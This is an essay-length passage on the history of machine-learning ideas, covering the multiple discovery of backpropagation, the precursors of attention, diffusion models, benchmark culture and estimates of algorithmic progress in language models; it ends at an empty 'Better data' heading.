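Backpropagation finds how every weight in a network affects the loss with one backward pass. Nudging the weights one at a time and rerunning the network would have taken 60 million extra runs for each step of gradient descent on AlexNet, which had 60 million weights. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) covers the general method, which works for any long calculation, not only neural networks. If the calculation consists of additions and multiplications, finding the slopes for all the variables takes at most three times as many multiplications as the calculation itself, however many variables there are.

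Many people found this or something very close to it:

| Date | Who | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| About 1960 | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson | Planning flight paths |
| Mid-1960s | Ostrowski | Models of chemical processes |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Estimating rounding errors |
| About 1971 | Paul Werbos | A mathematical model of the mind |
| 1980 | Bert Speelpenning | Software that writes code for derivatives |
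| 1982 | David Rumelhart | Training networks with several layers |
| 1987 | Andreas Griewank | Answering a colleague's challenge |

Linnainmaa thought of reverse-mode differentiation in a Copenhagen park. He described it in a master's thesis in Finnish and published part of the work in English in 1976, but never promoted it as an efficient way to compute gradients. Few people noticed it until Griewank phoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank had found the method independently in the summer of 1987, a year after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their backpropagation paper in *Nature*. These researchers worked in fields whose members rarely read each other's work, so they probably didn't copy one another. The chain rule was about 300 years old, and computers had made long calculations worth differentiating, which supports Merton's inference that discoveries become likely once their prerequisites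 exist.

It holds up less well for the use of the method in neural networks. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single artificial neuron by gradient descent around 1960, then spent years failing to train two layers. Their units output either 0 or 1. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the chain rule gives every earlier weight a slope of zero too. They needed units with a smooth output, but nearly everyone believed that real neurons either fired or didn't. Widrow later said he and Hoff would have "given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, according to *backstory of backpropagation*, a history that draws on interviews from the 1990s.

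Werbos did use units with usable slopes. He started by trying to turn Freud's flow of psychic energy into equations. By his account, Minsky refused to back him because nobody would believe two non-biologists who contradicted the biologists about neurons. His doctoral committee at Harvard was also sceptical. One member was Larry Ho, who is sometimes credited, along with Bryson, with inventing the method in control theory. The committee later decided that the idea would work but was too trivial for a thesis. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by applying it to forecasts of nationalism. He told this story about twenty years later, and he had a grievance. But Laveen Kanal, a pattern-recognition researcher who received the thesis from Werbos in 1975, separately admitted that it got buried on his desk.

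The necessary conditions existed by 1971, but they weren't enough. Ho knew the mathematics and Minsky knew the problem, yet neither was convinced when Werbos showed them how to combine the two.

Rumelhart arrived at backpropagation by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule to several layers of smooth units. Hinton told him it wouldn't work, partly because it would get stuck at settings where no small change would reduce the error, and worked on Boltzmann machines instead. After more than a year of trouble with those, Hinton asked his research group for volunteers to program backpropagation. Everyone refused, so he wrote it himself in a weekend. In his first test, he looked at the hidden units, didn't find the codes he expected, and concluded that the method had failed. Then he noticed that the error was zero, which meant it had worked.

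Schmidhuber's list of precursors, *Who invented backpropagation?*, includes related work by David Parker and LeCun in 1985, so several people were close by then. In a reply to Schmidhuber that Synced (2020) reported, Hinton wrote that Rumelhart had invented backpropagation independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his colleagues didn't know the history when they first published, so they failed to cite some of those people. Minsky's explanation for the delay was that the method typically took 100,000 repetitions, and computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it.

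### Two ancestors of attention

Schmidhuber bases his claim to the attention mechanism on his 1992 paper *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*. The weights of an ordinary network stay fixed after training. In Schmidhuber's system, one network learns to change the weights of another at every step of a sequence, so these "fast weights" serve as a short-term memory. He tested the system in two small experiments.

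Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, worked out how closely this matches the transformer. For each word, the system multiplies every entry of a value v by every entry of a key k and adds the resulting grid of numbers to the fast weights. It then reads the memory by multiplying the fast weights by a query q. The multiplication can be regrouped:

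(v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …

The right-hand side is attention without the softmax. In the earlier example with "bank", the query's dot products with "river", "bank" and "arrived" were 4, 2 and 0. Without softmax, attention gives 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (5, 5) + 0 × (0, 0) = (50, 10). The fast weight matrix for the same three words has the rows (20, 15, 25, 0) and (0, 5, 15, 0). Multiplying it by the query (1, 2, 0, 1) also gives (50, 10).

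Fast weights don't match attention that uses softmax. Softmax takes the exponential of each score separately, so the sum can't be regrouped, and the network has to keep every key and value. Its memory therefore grows with the text, whereas the fast weights in the example are eight numbers however many words there are. But a fixed memory with keys of 64 numbers can hold at most 64 associations before they start to interfere with each other. The 1992 system also used its input directly as the query. Apart from a scaling step, it is equivalent to "linear" transformers, which replace softmax to save computation, but not to the attention of 2014 or 2017. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the algebra.

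The other ancestor is older and in some ways closer. In 1964 E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed estimating an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on the more similar cases. To estimate the price of a house, for example, one would average the prices of other houses and count similar houses most. If x describes the new case, xᵢ the known cases and yᵢ their values, the estimate is

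Σ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ).

K is the kernel, a formula for similarity. A common choice is exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The squared distance equals |x|² + |xᵢ|² − 2x·xᵢ. The first term is the same for every known case, so it cancels in the division. If all the xᵢ have the same length, the second cancels too. This leaves exp(x·xᵢ/σ²), the weighting used in softmax attention, with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys, the yᵢ as values and σ² equal to √d.

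The main difference is how the two methods determine similarity. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) explains that the 1964 method uses only geometric distance, while attention learns from the answers what should count as similar. A transformer also learns its values and stacks many of these averages. Its similarities can be asymmetric, so "bank" can attend strongly to "river" while "river" attends only weakly to "bank". *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) points out that an asymmetric formula is not strictly a kernel, though a symmetric version did about as well in the paper's tests.

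The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reasonably calls kernel smoothing an early precursor of attention, but people noticed the resemblance late. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, found no published statement of it before Tsai and colleagues. Shalizi knew kernel smoothing well and had programmed neural networks since the early 1990s, yet he read the transformer paper several times without recognising it. He also concedes that a large and able group of researchers worked on kernel methods for years without producing anything like today's language models. The formula was therefore a smaller part of the invention than putting a learned average inside a network, where backpropagation could train everything that fed into it.

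### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, the method behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, took five years to get from a published idea to good pictures. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) took the idea from physics in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. A drop of ink in water spreads until no trace of its shape remains. Reversing this all at once seems very hard, but over a very short time the reverse process is, like the forward one, just a small random movement. So the group repeatedly added a little noise to training images until only noise was left, and trained a network to undo one small step. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

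This was an insight, because there was a reason to expect the method to work before it was tested, but the pictures weren't very good. Rival networks made sharper ones in a single pass. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method in a different way, by training a network to estimate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel connected the two lines of work in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). A noisy pixel is √a times the original plus √(1 − a) times some noise, where a shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the steps. If a is 0.25, the original is 0.8 and the noise is −1, the noisy pixel is 0.4 − 0.87, or −0.47. Ho and colleagues had the network guess the noise. If it correctly guesses −1, the 0.8 can be calculated. The theory gives each step a different weight in the loss. They dropped these weights, so nearly clean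 images, which are easier to denoise, counted for relatively less. They tested the two changes separately using FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike.

| The network predicts | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the slightly cleaner image | Weighted, as in the theory | 13.2 |
| The average of the slightly cleaner image | Unweighted | Training was unstable |
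| The noise | Weighted, as in the theory | 13.5 |
| The noise | Unweighted | 3.2 |

Neither change helped by itself. An engineer, or a program, that tried one change at a time and kept only improvements would have rejected both. Ho and colleagues had a reason to combine them, because predicting the noise gives the loss the same form as Song and Ermon's. They also had a much better network, with attention layers. Since all four rows use that network, the table can't show how much it contributed. But the delay was probably due more to missing components than to neglect.

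### Waiting for the hardware

Bahdanau told Karpathy that attention was a nearly obvious idea that only needed GPUs fast enough to make people take deep learning seriously. Turing Post found no evidence that Schmidhuber's work had influenced him. About six weeks after his own paper, Bahdanau saw one by Alex Graves with what he considered exactly the same idea, which Graves had reached for different reasons. These two inventions, within two months of each other, are much better evidence for Merton's inference than attention's resemblance to a formula from 1964. Bahdanau's account is also more believable because it reduces his own credit.

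Still, ideas tend to look obvious to the people who had them, and the experts on kernels had missed this one. The GPUs may have mattered less directly than he suggests. They made recurrent translators worth building, and those translators' failures on long sentences gave him a problem to solve.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, made a general argument of this kind in a 2020 essay, "The Hardware Lottery". An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the many simple parallel calculations they require. In 2012 Google researchers used 1,000 machines to train a network with about a billion connections. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained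 one of that size on three machines with GPUs. Hooker suspects that some ideas are losing the lottery now, possibly including the capsule network, a design of Hinton's that runs poorly on chips built for multiplying large matrices.

The main objection to Hooker's "hardware lottery" is that nobody can tell an unlucky idea from a bad one without building hardware that suits it. Capsule networks, for example, might do no better on other chips. The word "lottery" also implies that the hardware arrived by chance. This was roughly true in 2012, when researchers used chips made for video games, but Shazeer and his colleagues chose attention partly because it suited the chips they had, and Google was by then designing its own chips for neural networks. Hooker replies that specialised chips make it even more expensive to try anything different.

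### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, explains success differently in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argues that throughout 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have always eventually outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject, and by a large margin. One of his examples is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. He gives similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

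In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale best. He means search by the finished program, such as looking ahead through chess moves, though readers sometimes take the essay as evidence that researchers find new methods by brute force. His claim is about which methods succeed, and it is compatible with any account of how people find them. Rumelhart, Bahdanau and Sohl-Dickstein each arrived at a general method that benefits from more computation, and none of them found it by brute force. Rumelhart extended an old rule, Bahdanau thought about how people translate, and Sohl-Dickstein borrowed from physics.

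Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, raised the main objection to Sutton's essay within days, in "A Better Lesson". He argued that people still supply human knowledge, but now through the design of the network and the choice of data. Convolution is an example, though Sutton's essay allows for it as one of the few assumptions that remain. But unless someone decides beforehand how much built-in knowledge a "general" method may have, it is easy to call whichever method won general. The lesson is also no guide to when a general method will succeed. Backpropagation was as general in 1971 as in 2012, but anyone who chose it in 1971 had to wait decades for it to succeed.

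### Missing cases

Hindsight makes old work look closer to new work than it was. *backstory of backpropagation* credits Rosenblatt's 1962 book with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. The diagram may well look the same, but residual connections are useful mainly because they help gradients get through many layers, and Rosenblatt didn't use gradient descent.

Priority disputes also influence which old papers people look for. Schmidhuber and others have searched for precursors of backpropagation and attention because the credit is worth having, but nobody has much reason to look for precursors of AlexNet's response normalisation, which soon fell out of use. Famous ideas may therefore seem to have more precursors than ordinary ones because more people have looked. Scientists who claim not to care about priority aren't reliable on the subject. Merton's rule of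 thumb was that a biography describing its subject as indifferent to priority usually recounts a priority dispute a few pages later.

The most serious gap is ideas that only one person found. Merton believed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him, and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) describes critics who object that the theory doesn't account for these single discoveries. No list of multiples can answer them, because an idea that one person had and never shared isn't on any list. We know about Linnainmaa's thesis because his idea became important for other reasons. If many good ideas have disappeared, the record makes progress look less dependent on individuals than it is.

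Publication can hide how close other groups were to the same invention. After Google's eight-person team posted the transformer paper in June 2017, nobody who read it could invent the transformer independently, even if another group had been a few months away. ByteNet and ConvS2S show that others were already trying to get rid of recurrence. The lack of a second inventor is therefore poor evidence that the transformer needed that particular team.

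## Studies of how the research community changed course

Thousands of researchers decide whether an invention changes a field by using it or ignoring it, but lists of inventors leave them out. A few studies examine these researchers through interviews, citations and publication records, though the literature is patchy. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog complain that machine learning practitioners have no training in historical method, while historians who study the field mostly write for other audiences. They add that counting papers can reveal a trend but seldom the reason for it. One researcher suggested on a mailing list that historians could sort out the disputes in a hundred years, but by then it would be too late to interview the people involved.

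### How scores came to settle arguments

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) covers 1956 to 2021, using 45 interviews, archives and counts of papers from 14 leading venues. Koch and Peterson found that AI had no agreed way to tell good ideas from bad ones for its first thirty years. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave large grants to a few famous people and let them choose their own problems. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and relied partly on how nervous the speakers looked.

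After enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1980s, DARPA tried holding contests in speech recognition. Each team's program had to transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The most accurate team won the grant, and every team had to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics to find the most likely words for a stretch of sound. The statistical model, a type linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won narrowly that year and easily the next, against a larger field.

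Language researchers give a similar account of how these contests spread. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 of them for about an hour each. The older ones recalled a small community in which a demonstration succeeded if it showed a machine doing something new. Judging work this way became harder as the field grew, from 715 publishing authors in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and scores let strangers compare their results. Some participants thought funders then lost patience with ideas that scored badly at first, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Others were glad that the field had dropped elegant methods that didn't work.

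The interviewers found some participants by asking earlier ones for names, so the sample may overrepresent people who know and agree with each other. The interviews also began the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which may have influenced what participants remembered.

### The quarrel over convexity

Researchers neglected neural networks partly because of their low scores and partly because their loss functions are not convex. A loss function is convex if it is shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill from any point leads to the bottom. Support vector machines have convex losses, but the loss of a neural network has many hollows, and gradient descent may settle in a poor one. According to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), reviewers raised this objection for years. In 2007, when the organisers of the main machine learning conference turned down papers by LeCun and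 his allies, the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel. LeCun's talk was titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He has since argued that if a method works without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is the wrong one.

The objection was mathematically correct, but with enough data most local minima turned out to be good enough. The two camps disagreed about standards. The critics wanted a proof that training would find the best solution, while neural network researchers wanted accurate predictions on large, messy datasets. The neural network researchers therefore had to argue for the kind of test on which their methods later won.

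Cardon and colleagues draw on three anonymous interviews with French researchers and a large body of citations. One interviewee misremembers both AlexNet's size and its error rate, so the anecdotes need some care. For the citation analysis, they used keywords to collect 65,522 publications on symbolic AI and 106,278 on neural networks. Neural network publications clearly outnumber symbolic ones from the mid-1990s, yet they also date the neural networks' worst years to 1995–2007. Both can be true, because the count compares neural networks with expert systems and logic programming but leaves out support vector machines, which were the more important rival by then.

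### Who moved after 2012

Koch and Peterson searched about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the number on each of the other four stayed roughly flat, so their share fell as the field grew quickly. These counts can't distinguish researchers who switched to neural networks from those who were new to the field.

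Bao and colleagues instead followed 5,359 individuals who published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. For each person and year, they used a language model to score from 0 to 100 how similar the new titles and abstracts were to that person's earlier ones. This score, called persistence, averaged only about 41. They measured a paper's impact by its citation rank, from 0 to 100, among papers at the same conference that year.

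After 2012, researchers with 10 more points of persistence published on average 0.28 more papers a year, but their citation rank was about 1.8 points lower, after adjusting for collaborators and past performance. The citation penalty was near zero until 2015 and reached about 2.8 points by 2022. Researchers who waited a couple of years to see whether deep learning would last therefore lost little by waiting.

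Prolific researchers changed the least. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with about 3 more points of persistence, while moving from the middle of the citation ranking to the top was associated with less than 1 point. So the finding that successful researchers switched more slowly is mainly about people who published a lot, and they had the most output to lose by retraining.

These effects are modest. The measured factors together explain about 3 percent of the year-to-year variation in people's citation ranks, and topic popularity accounts for roughly a fifth of the penalty. Bao and colleagues also matched 926 pairs of more and less persistent researchers who had similar records before 2013. The persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

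Persistence also doesn't necessarily mean rejecting deep learning. Someone who had worked on neural networks since the 1990s and continued would count as persistent, while someone who switched from one old method to another would count as adaptable. The sample excludes anyone who first published at these conferences after 2012, so it can't show how much newcomers contributed to the shift.

### The rush after a breakthrough

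Participants in Gururaja and colleagues' study described a cycle. After an influential paper, other researchers rush to apply its method to every available task, which one participant called "land grab stuff". This happened after AlexNet, and again after BERT, a pretrained transformer that Google released in 2018. When the easy applications run out, researchers study the method's flaws and try new designs, until one of those starts another rush. Participants tended to look down on this work, but it shows where a method fails and attracts citations. One joked that they could find their own papers of this kind by sorting their publications by citations.

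They disagreed about how to classify the training of ever larger models. Some called it a reliable recipe that needed only money. Others considered it exploration, because large models had developed unexpected abilities and the engineering was harder than outsiders thought.

Koch and Peterson think the field got stuck in the rush. If a paper needs a record score, the safest project is a small improvement to the current best method. Companies had a similar reason to keep scaling up. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that more data and computation guarantee some improvement, whereas nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later preprint on the same history, adds that deep networks are so opaque that researchers found it hard to judge them by anything except accuracy, which made the scores matter even more.

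But researchers were already competing for record scores in the 1990s and 2000s, when decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian methods were each popular for a time. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this, and say that the methods were then about equally accurate. So competition for scores can't have narrowed the field by itself. It did so once one method kept improving with more data and faster chips, and at that point concentrating on that method may simply have been sensible. Koch and Peterson also write that there were essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021, which is hard to accept unless diffusion models are excluded.

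### The community as a search

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, is much more enthusiastic about this culture. His *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes the speed of recent progress to sharing data, sharing code and competing on challenge problems. A challenge problem consists of a public dataset, a scoring rule, a group of competitors and a public ranking. When all of this is free and immediate, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and post a new score. Donoho argues that progress is slower if any of the three practices is missing.

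| Missing practice | What goes wrong | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge problems | Nobody has defined what would count as an improvement | Exploratory data analysis |
| Shared code | Competitors can't build on the winner's method | The million-dollar Netflix contest |
| Shared data | Other groups can't work on the same problem | Studies of private medical records |

The whole research community can be treated as one distributed search, in which papers are the candidates, benchmarks are the evaluator, and researchers keep the winners by copying them. Donoho comes close to this view when he describes thousands of people tweaking each other's models to climb a ranking. The 1987 speech contest fits it well, since a method that many experts despised was selected because of its scores.

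Scores alone don't explain which ideas survived. Neural networks scored badly, or no better than simpler methods, for about a decade, and most researchers dropped them. A few laboratories continued the work because a Canadian research institute kept funding it and a small group believed in it. Search programs can also keep some weak candidates for variety, but they do so by following a rule, whereas these researchers had reasons for their belief.

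GPT-3 also became influential despite setting few records, whereas a search that kept only the winners would have ignored it. The most important new methods were not small variations on the previous winner. Bahdanau, for example, arrived at attention by thinking about why translation models failed on long sentences. Even in ordinary papers, researchers react to each other's latest results, which is closer to engineering iteration on a very large scale than to search. The comparison with search explains how the field selects methods much better than it explains where they come from.

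It also leaves open who supplies the search space. DARPA's managers picked speech, and Li picked photographs of everyday objects. Koch and Peterson report that companies and elite universities now produce most of the benchmarks in use. Gururaja and colleagues heard that researchers increasingly choose methods that are easy to build with the standard software tools, an effect they call a software lottery, after Hooker's hardware lottery. Nobody could have arrived at ImageNet by moving up an existing benchmark's rankings, because Li was proposing a new benchmark.

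Benchmark scores can also mislead researchers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that statisticians used to advise locking test data away, but machine learning researchers put theirs online for anyone to use as often as they liked. If 1,000 teams enter programs with a true accuracy of 80 percent on a test of 10,000 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the programs' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 81.3 percent, and the other teams may spend months copying a method that is no better than theirs. Real programs tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces this effect. AlexNet's 11-point lead was far too large to be due to chance, but many papers claim a gain of a point or less.

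Even a real gain in a benchmark score may mean less than it seems to. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that a score measures performance on one dataset, so conclusions about image recognition in general depend on assumptions about how that dataset relates to other images.

### Whether another method could have won

Donoho thinks that if AlexNet had not appeared in 2012, or the transformer in 2017, the search would have led to other methods that filled the same roles. Companies spent billions on deep learning after 2012, and he expects that equal spending would have improved its rivals similarly. His evidence is that challenge problems had already brought fingerprint, face and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance without deep learning. He also cites later work showing that a different and more efficient design could have matched AlexNet's gain.

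However, matching one result in hindsight is easier than producing ten years of further gains. Koch and Peterson found that other families of methods couldn't use graphics chips and large datasets as well as neural networks could, and Cardon and colleagues say the same of support vector machines. One reason is that standard kernel methods, such as support vector machines, compare every training example with every other. For ImageNet's 1.2 million contest photographs, that means about 1.4 trillion comparisons. Ten times as many photographs would require a hundred times as many comparisons, but the computation needed for one pass of gradient descent through the data would rise only tenfold for a neural network. Some neural networks also benefit more from scale than others. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows with training compute.

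Donoho could answer that people might have removed this obstacle if they had been paid to. Some had already started. In 2007, Ben Recht and Rahimi, who later compared deep learning to alchemy, published a way to train kernel methods with much less computation. But kernel methods had most of the field's attention for roughly a decade before 2012. A French deep learning pioneer told Cardon and colleagues that researchers wrote thousands of papers on convex methods in those years, and that none of their machines worked when large amounts of data arrived. That researcher was on the winning side, however, and kernel methods never received a budget like the one deep learning later did. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model at several budgets and measure how quickly each improves.

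## What each innovation was worth when measured again

Nobody ran a well-funded comparison of kernel methods and deep networks, but researchers have since compared older and newer language models by measuring how much computation each needs to reach the same score. The results bear on whether the field advanced by a few large steps or many small ones. Search and engineering iteration are good at finding small improvements to a system that already works, so if most of the progress came from small steps, insight may explain less of it than the famous papers suggest.

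### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a loss of 3 and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. A developer can use the new method to train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute or, if the gain is the same at larger budgets, use the full 10²⁰ operations to train a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁰ with the old method.

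Successive gains multiply, at least in theory, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute, and two improvements reduce this by factors of 2 and 10, leaving 5 units. If the twofold improvement came first, it saved 50 units and the tenfold one saved 45, so the smaller improvement seems to deserve more credit. If the tenfold improvement came first, it saved 90 units and the twofold one saved 5.

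Researchers usually give shares of progress on a log scale, so that the shares don't depend on which improvement came first. If one improvement gives a 10-fold gain and another gives a 2-fold gain, together they give a 20-fold gain. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the first improvement's share is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of 20, or 77 percent, and the second's is the other 23 percent.

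### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) produced the estimate that most later work tries to explain. It used published results for about 230 language models to fit a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and training text count for more in later years. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months.

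The trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The calculation starts in 2014, the first year for which Ho and colleagues knew a model's training compute, although later papers often date the figure from 2012, when the data begin. Compute budgets grew about a million-fold over the same period, so better algorithms account for roughly 40 percent of the combined growth on a log scale.

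Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Their method also can't separate the effects of better algorithms and better training text, and they assume that all developers in a given year are equally skilled. In a later newsletter post for Epoch AI, one of the paper's authors called Parker Whitfill's critique of this last assumption "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The critique implies that progress might have been as much as nine times slower.

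Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured progress in image recognition more directly, by rerunning well-known classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. That is about half the speed that Ho and colleagues estimate for language.

They also estimated the transformer's own contribution at 9.6-fold, or about 23 percent of the total on a log scale. Most of the progress therefore came from everything else, which seems to favour many small steps. But their formula gave the transformer almost the same advantage at every budget, so if its advantage grew as budgets rose, that growth would have been counted as general progress over time. They tried about 90 formulas, and some in which the effect of scale changed over time fitted the data nearly as well, so published results alone couldn't settle the matter.

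### Taking a transformer apart

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and adjusted the step size for each variant. They then measured how much extra compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
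|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each operation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions by rotating the queries and keys | The sine and cosine patterns of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a recent activation function | GeLU, an earlier one | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling | The standard formula | 1.09 |
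| Newer step-size schedules | The schedule of 2017 | Under 1.05 |

Engineers spent years on parts like these, and each saved less than half the compute. Together they saved less than multiplying the gains in the table would predict. When the group reversed four of the changes made since 2017 at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold drop. Moving from an LSTM to the modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold, whereas multiplication predicts 21.7-fold.

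Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T because the rest of it was designed for a different engine. The test would then exaggerate how much the new engine contributed. Something similar probably happens when two changes both make training steadier and either would be enough.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through many training runs, while single runs give 2.7 and 5.9. A loss of 5.3 is also a very easy target, since it means giving the right token a probability of about half a percent.

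The group then added estimates from other papers for improvements that are hard to test in a tiny model: 2-fold for mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of its parameters on each token), 3-fold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of nearly 300 unaccounted for.

### Gains that grow with the budget

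The missing factor could come from innovations that become more valuable as training compute grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of innovation by their effect on a line plotting capability against the logarithm of compute. A scale-invariant innovation shifts the line without changing its slope, so it is worth the same at any amount of compute. A scale-dependent innovation changes the slope, so a comparison between small models can greatly understate its value in a large one.

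To look for such changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute, C:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. The important difference is between the exponents. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs more compute than the transformer by a factor that grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is now the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore makes this factor about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the factor was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4.

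A transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern transformer's. Switching from AdamW to plain gradient descent also barely changed the exponent. The refinements and AdamW therefore seem to help about equally at any size, and only the step from the LSTM to the transformer changed the exponent much.

The group extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical large training run in 2023.

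| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers, sized by the 2020 scaling rule | 352 | 72% |
| The Chinchilla correction to that rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88 percent of the total. The correction's share comes from a formula rather than an experiment, and it assumes that developers actually switched from one rule to the other. Ho and colleagues had separately calculated a 2- to 4-fold gain from the correction at the largest budgets, which agrees well with this estimate.

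The first row needs more caution. Training a transformer with 29 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the 6ND rule, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The group changed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Making the same change in a different way gave a range from 17-fold to more than 2 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so the shares are more reliable than the total.

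The test may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the group found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they admit that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap. However, their training texts were only 128 tokens long. Transformers usually gain more from long texts, so the test could have understated the transformer's advantage.

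In an older study, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translation model with 61 times less compute. Gundlach's curves give a 77-fold reduction at 2017 compute budgets. The agreement is encouraging but only a partial check, because the older comparison includes any other improvements made in those three years.

Gundlach's total is 3,360-fold over eleven years, compared with 22,000-fold over nine. The totals differ by a factor of 6.5, but the real shortfall is larger because Gundlach's total covers a longer period. The annual rates are about 2.1-fold and 3.0-fold. Better data might explain the difference, or there may be many small improvements that nobody has tested.

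If the curves are roughly right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was one invention whose benefit grew as developers bought more chips. The measured rate of progress then depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. In one example, developers train a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last, and have no new ideas after the first year. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

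The post for Epoch AI accepts that scale dependence is part of the answer but calls the extrapolation heroic. It adds that models improved a lot in the year before it appeared, though training compute grew little, and a steeper curve can't explain that improvement. It suggests that better training data is the more likely reason.

### Better data

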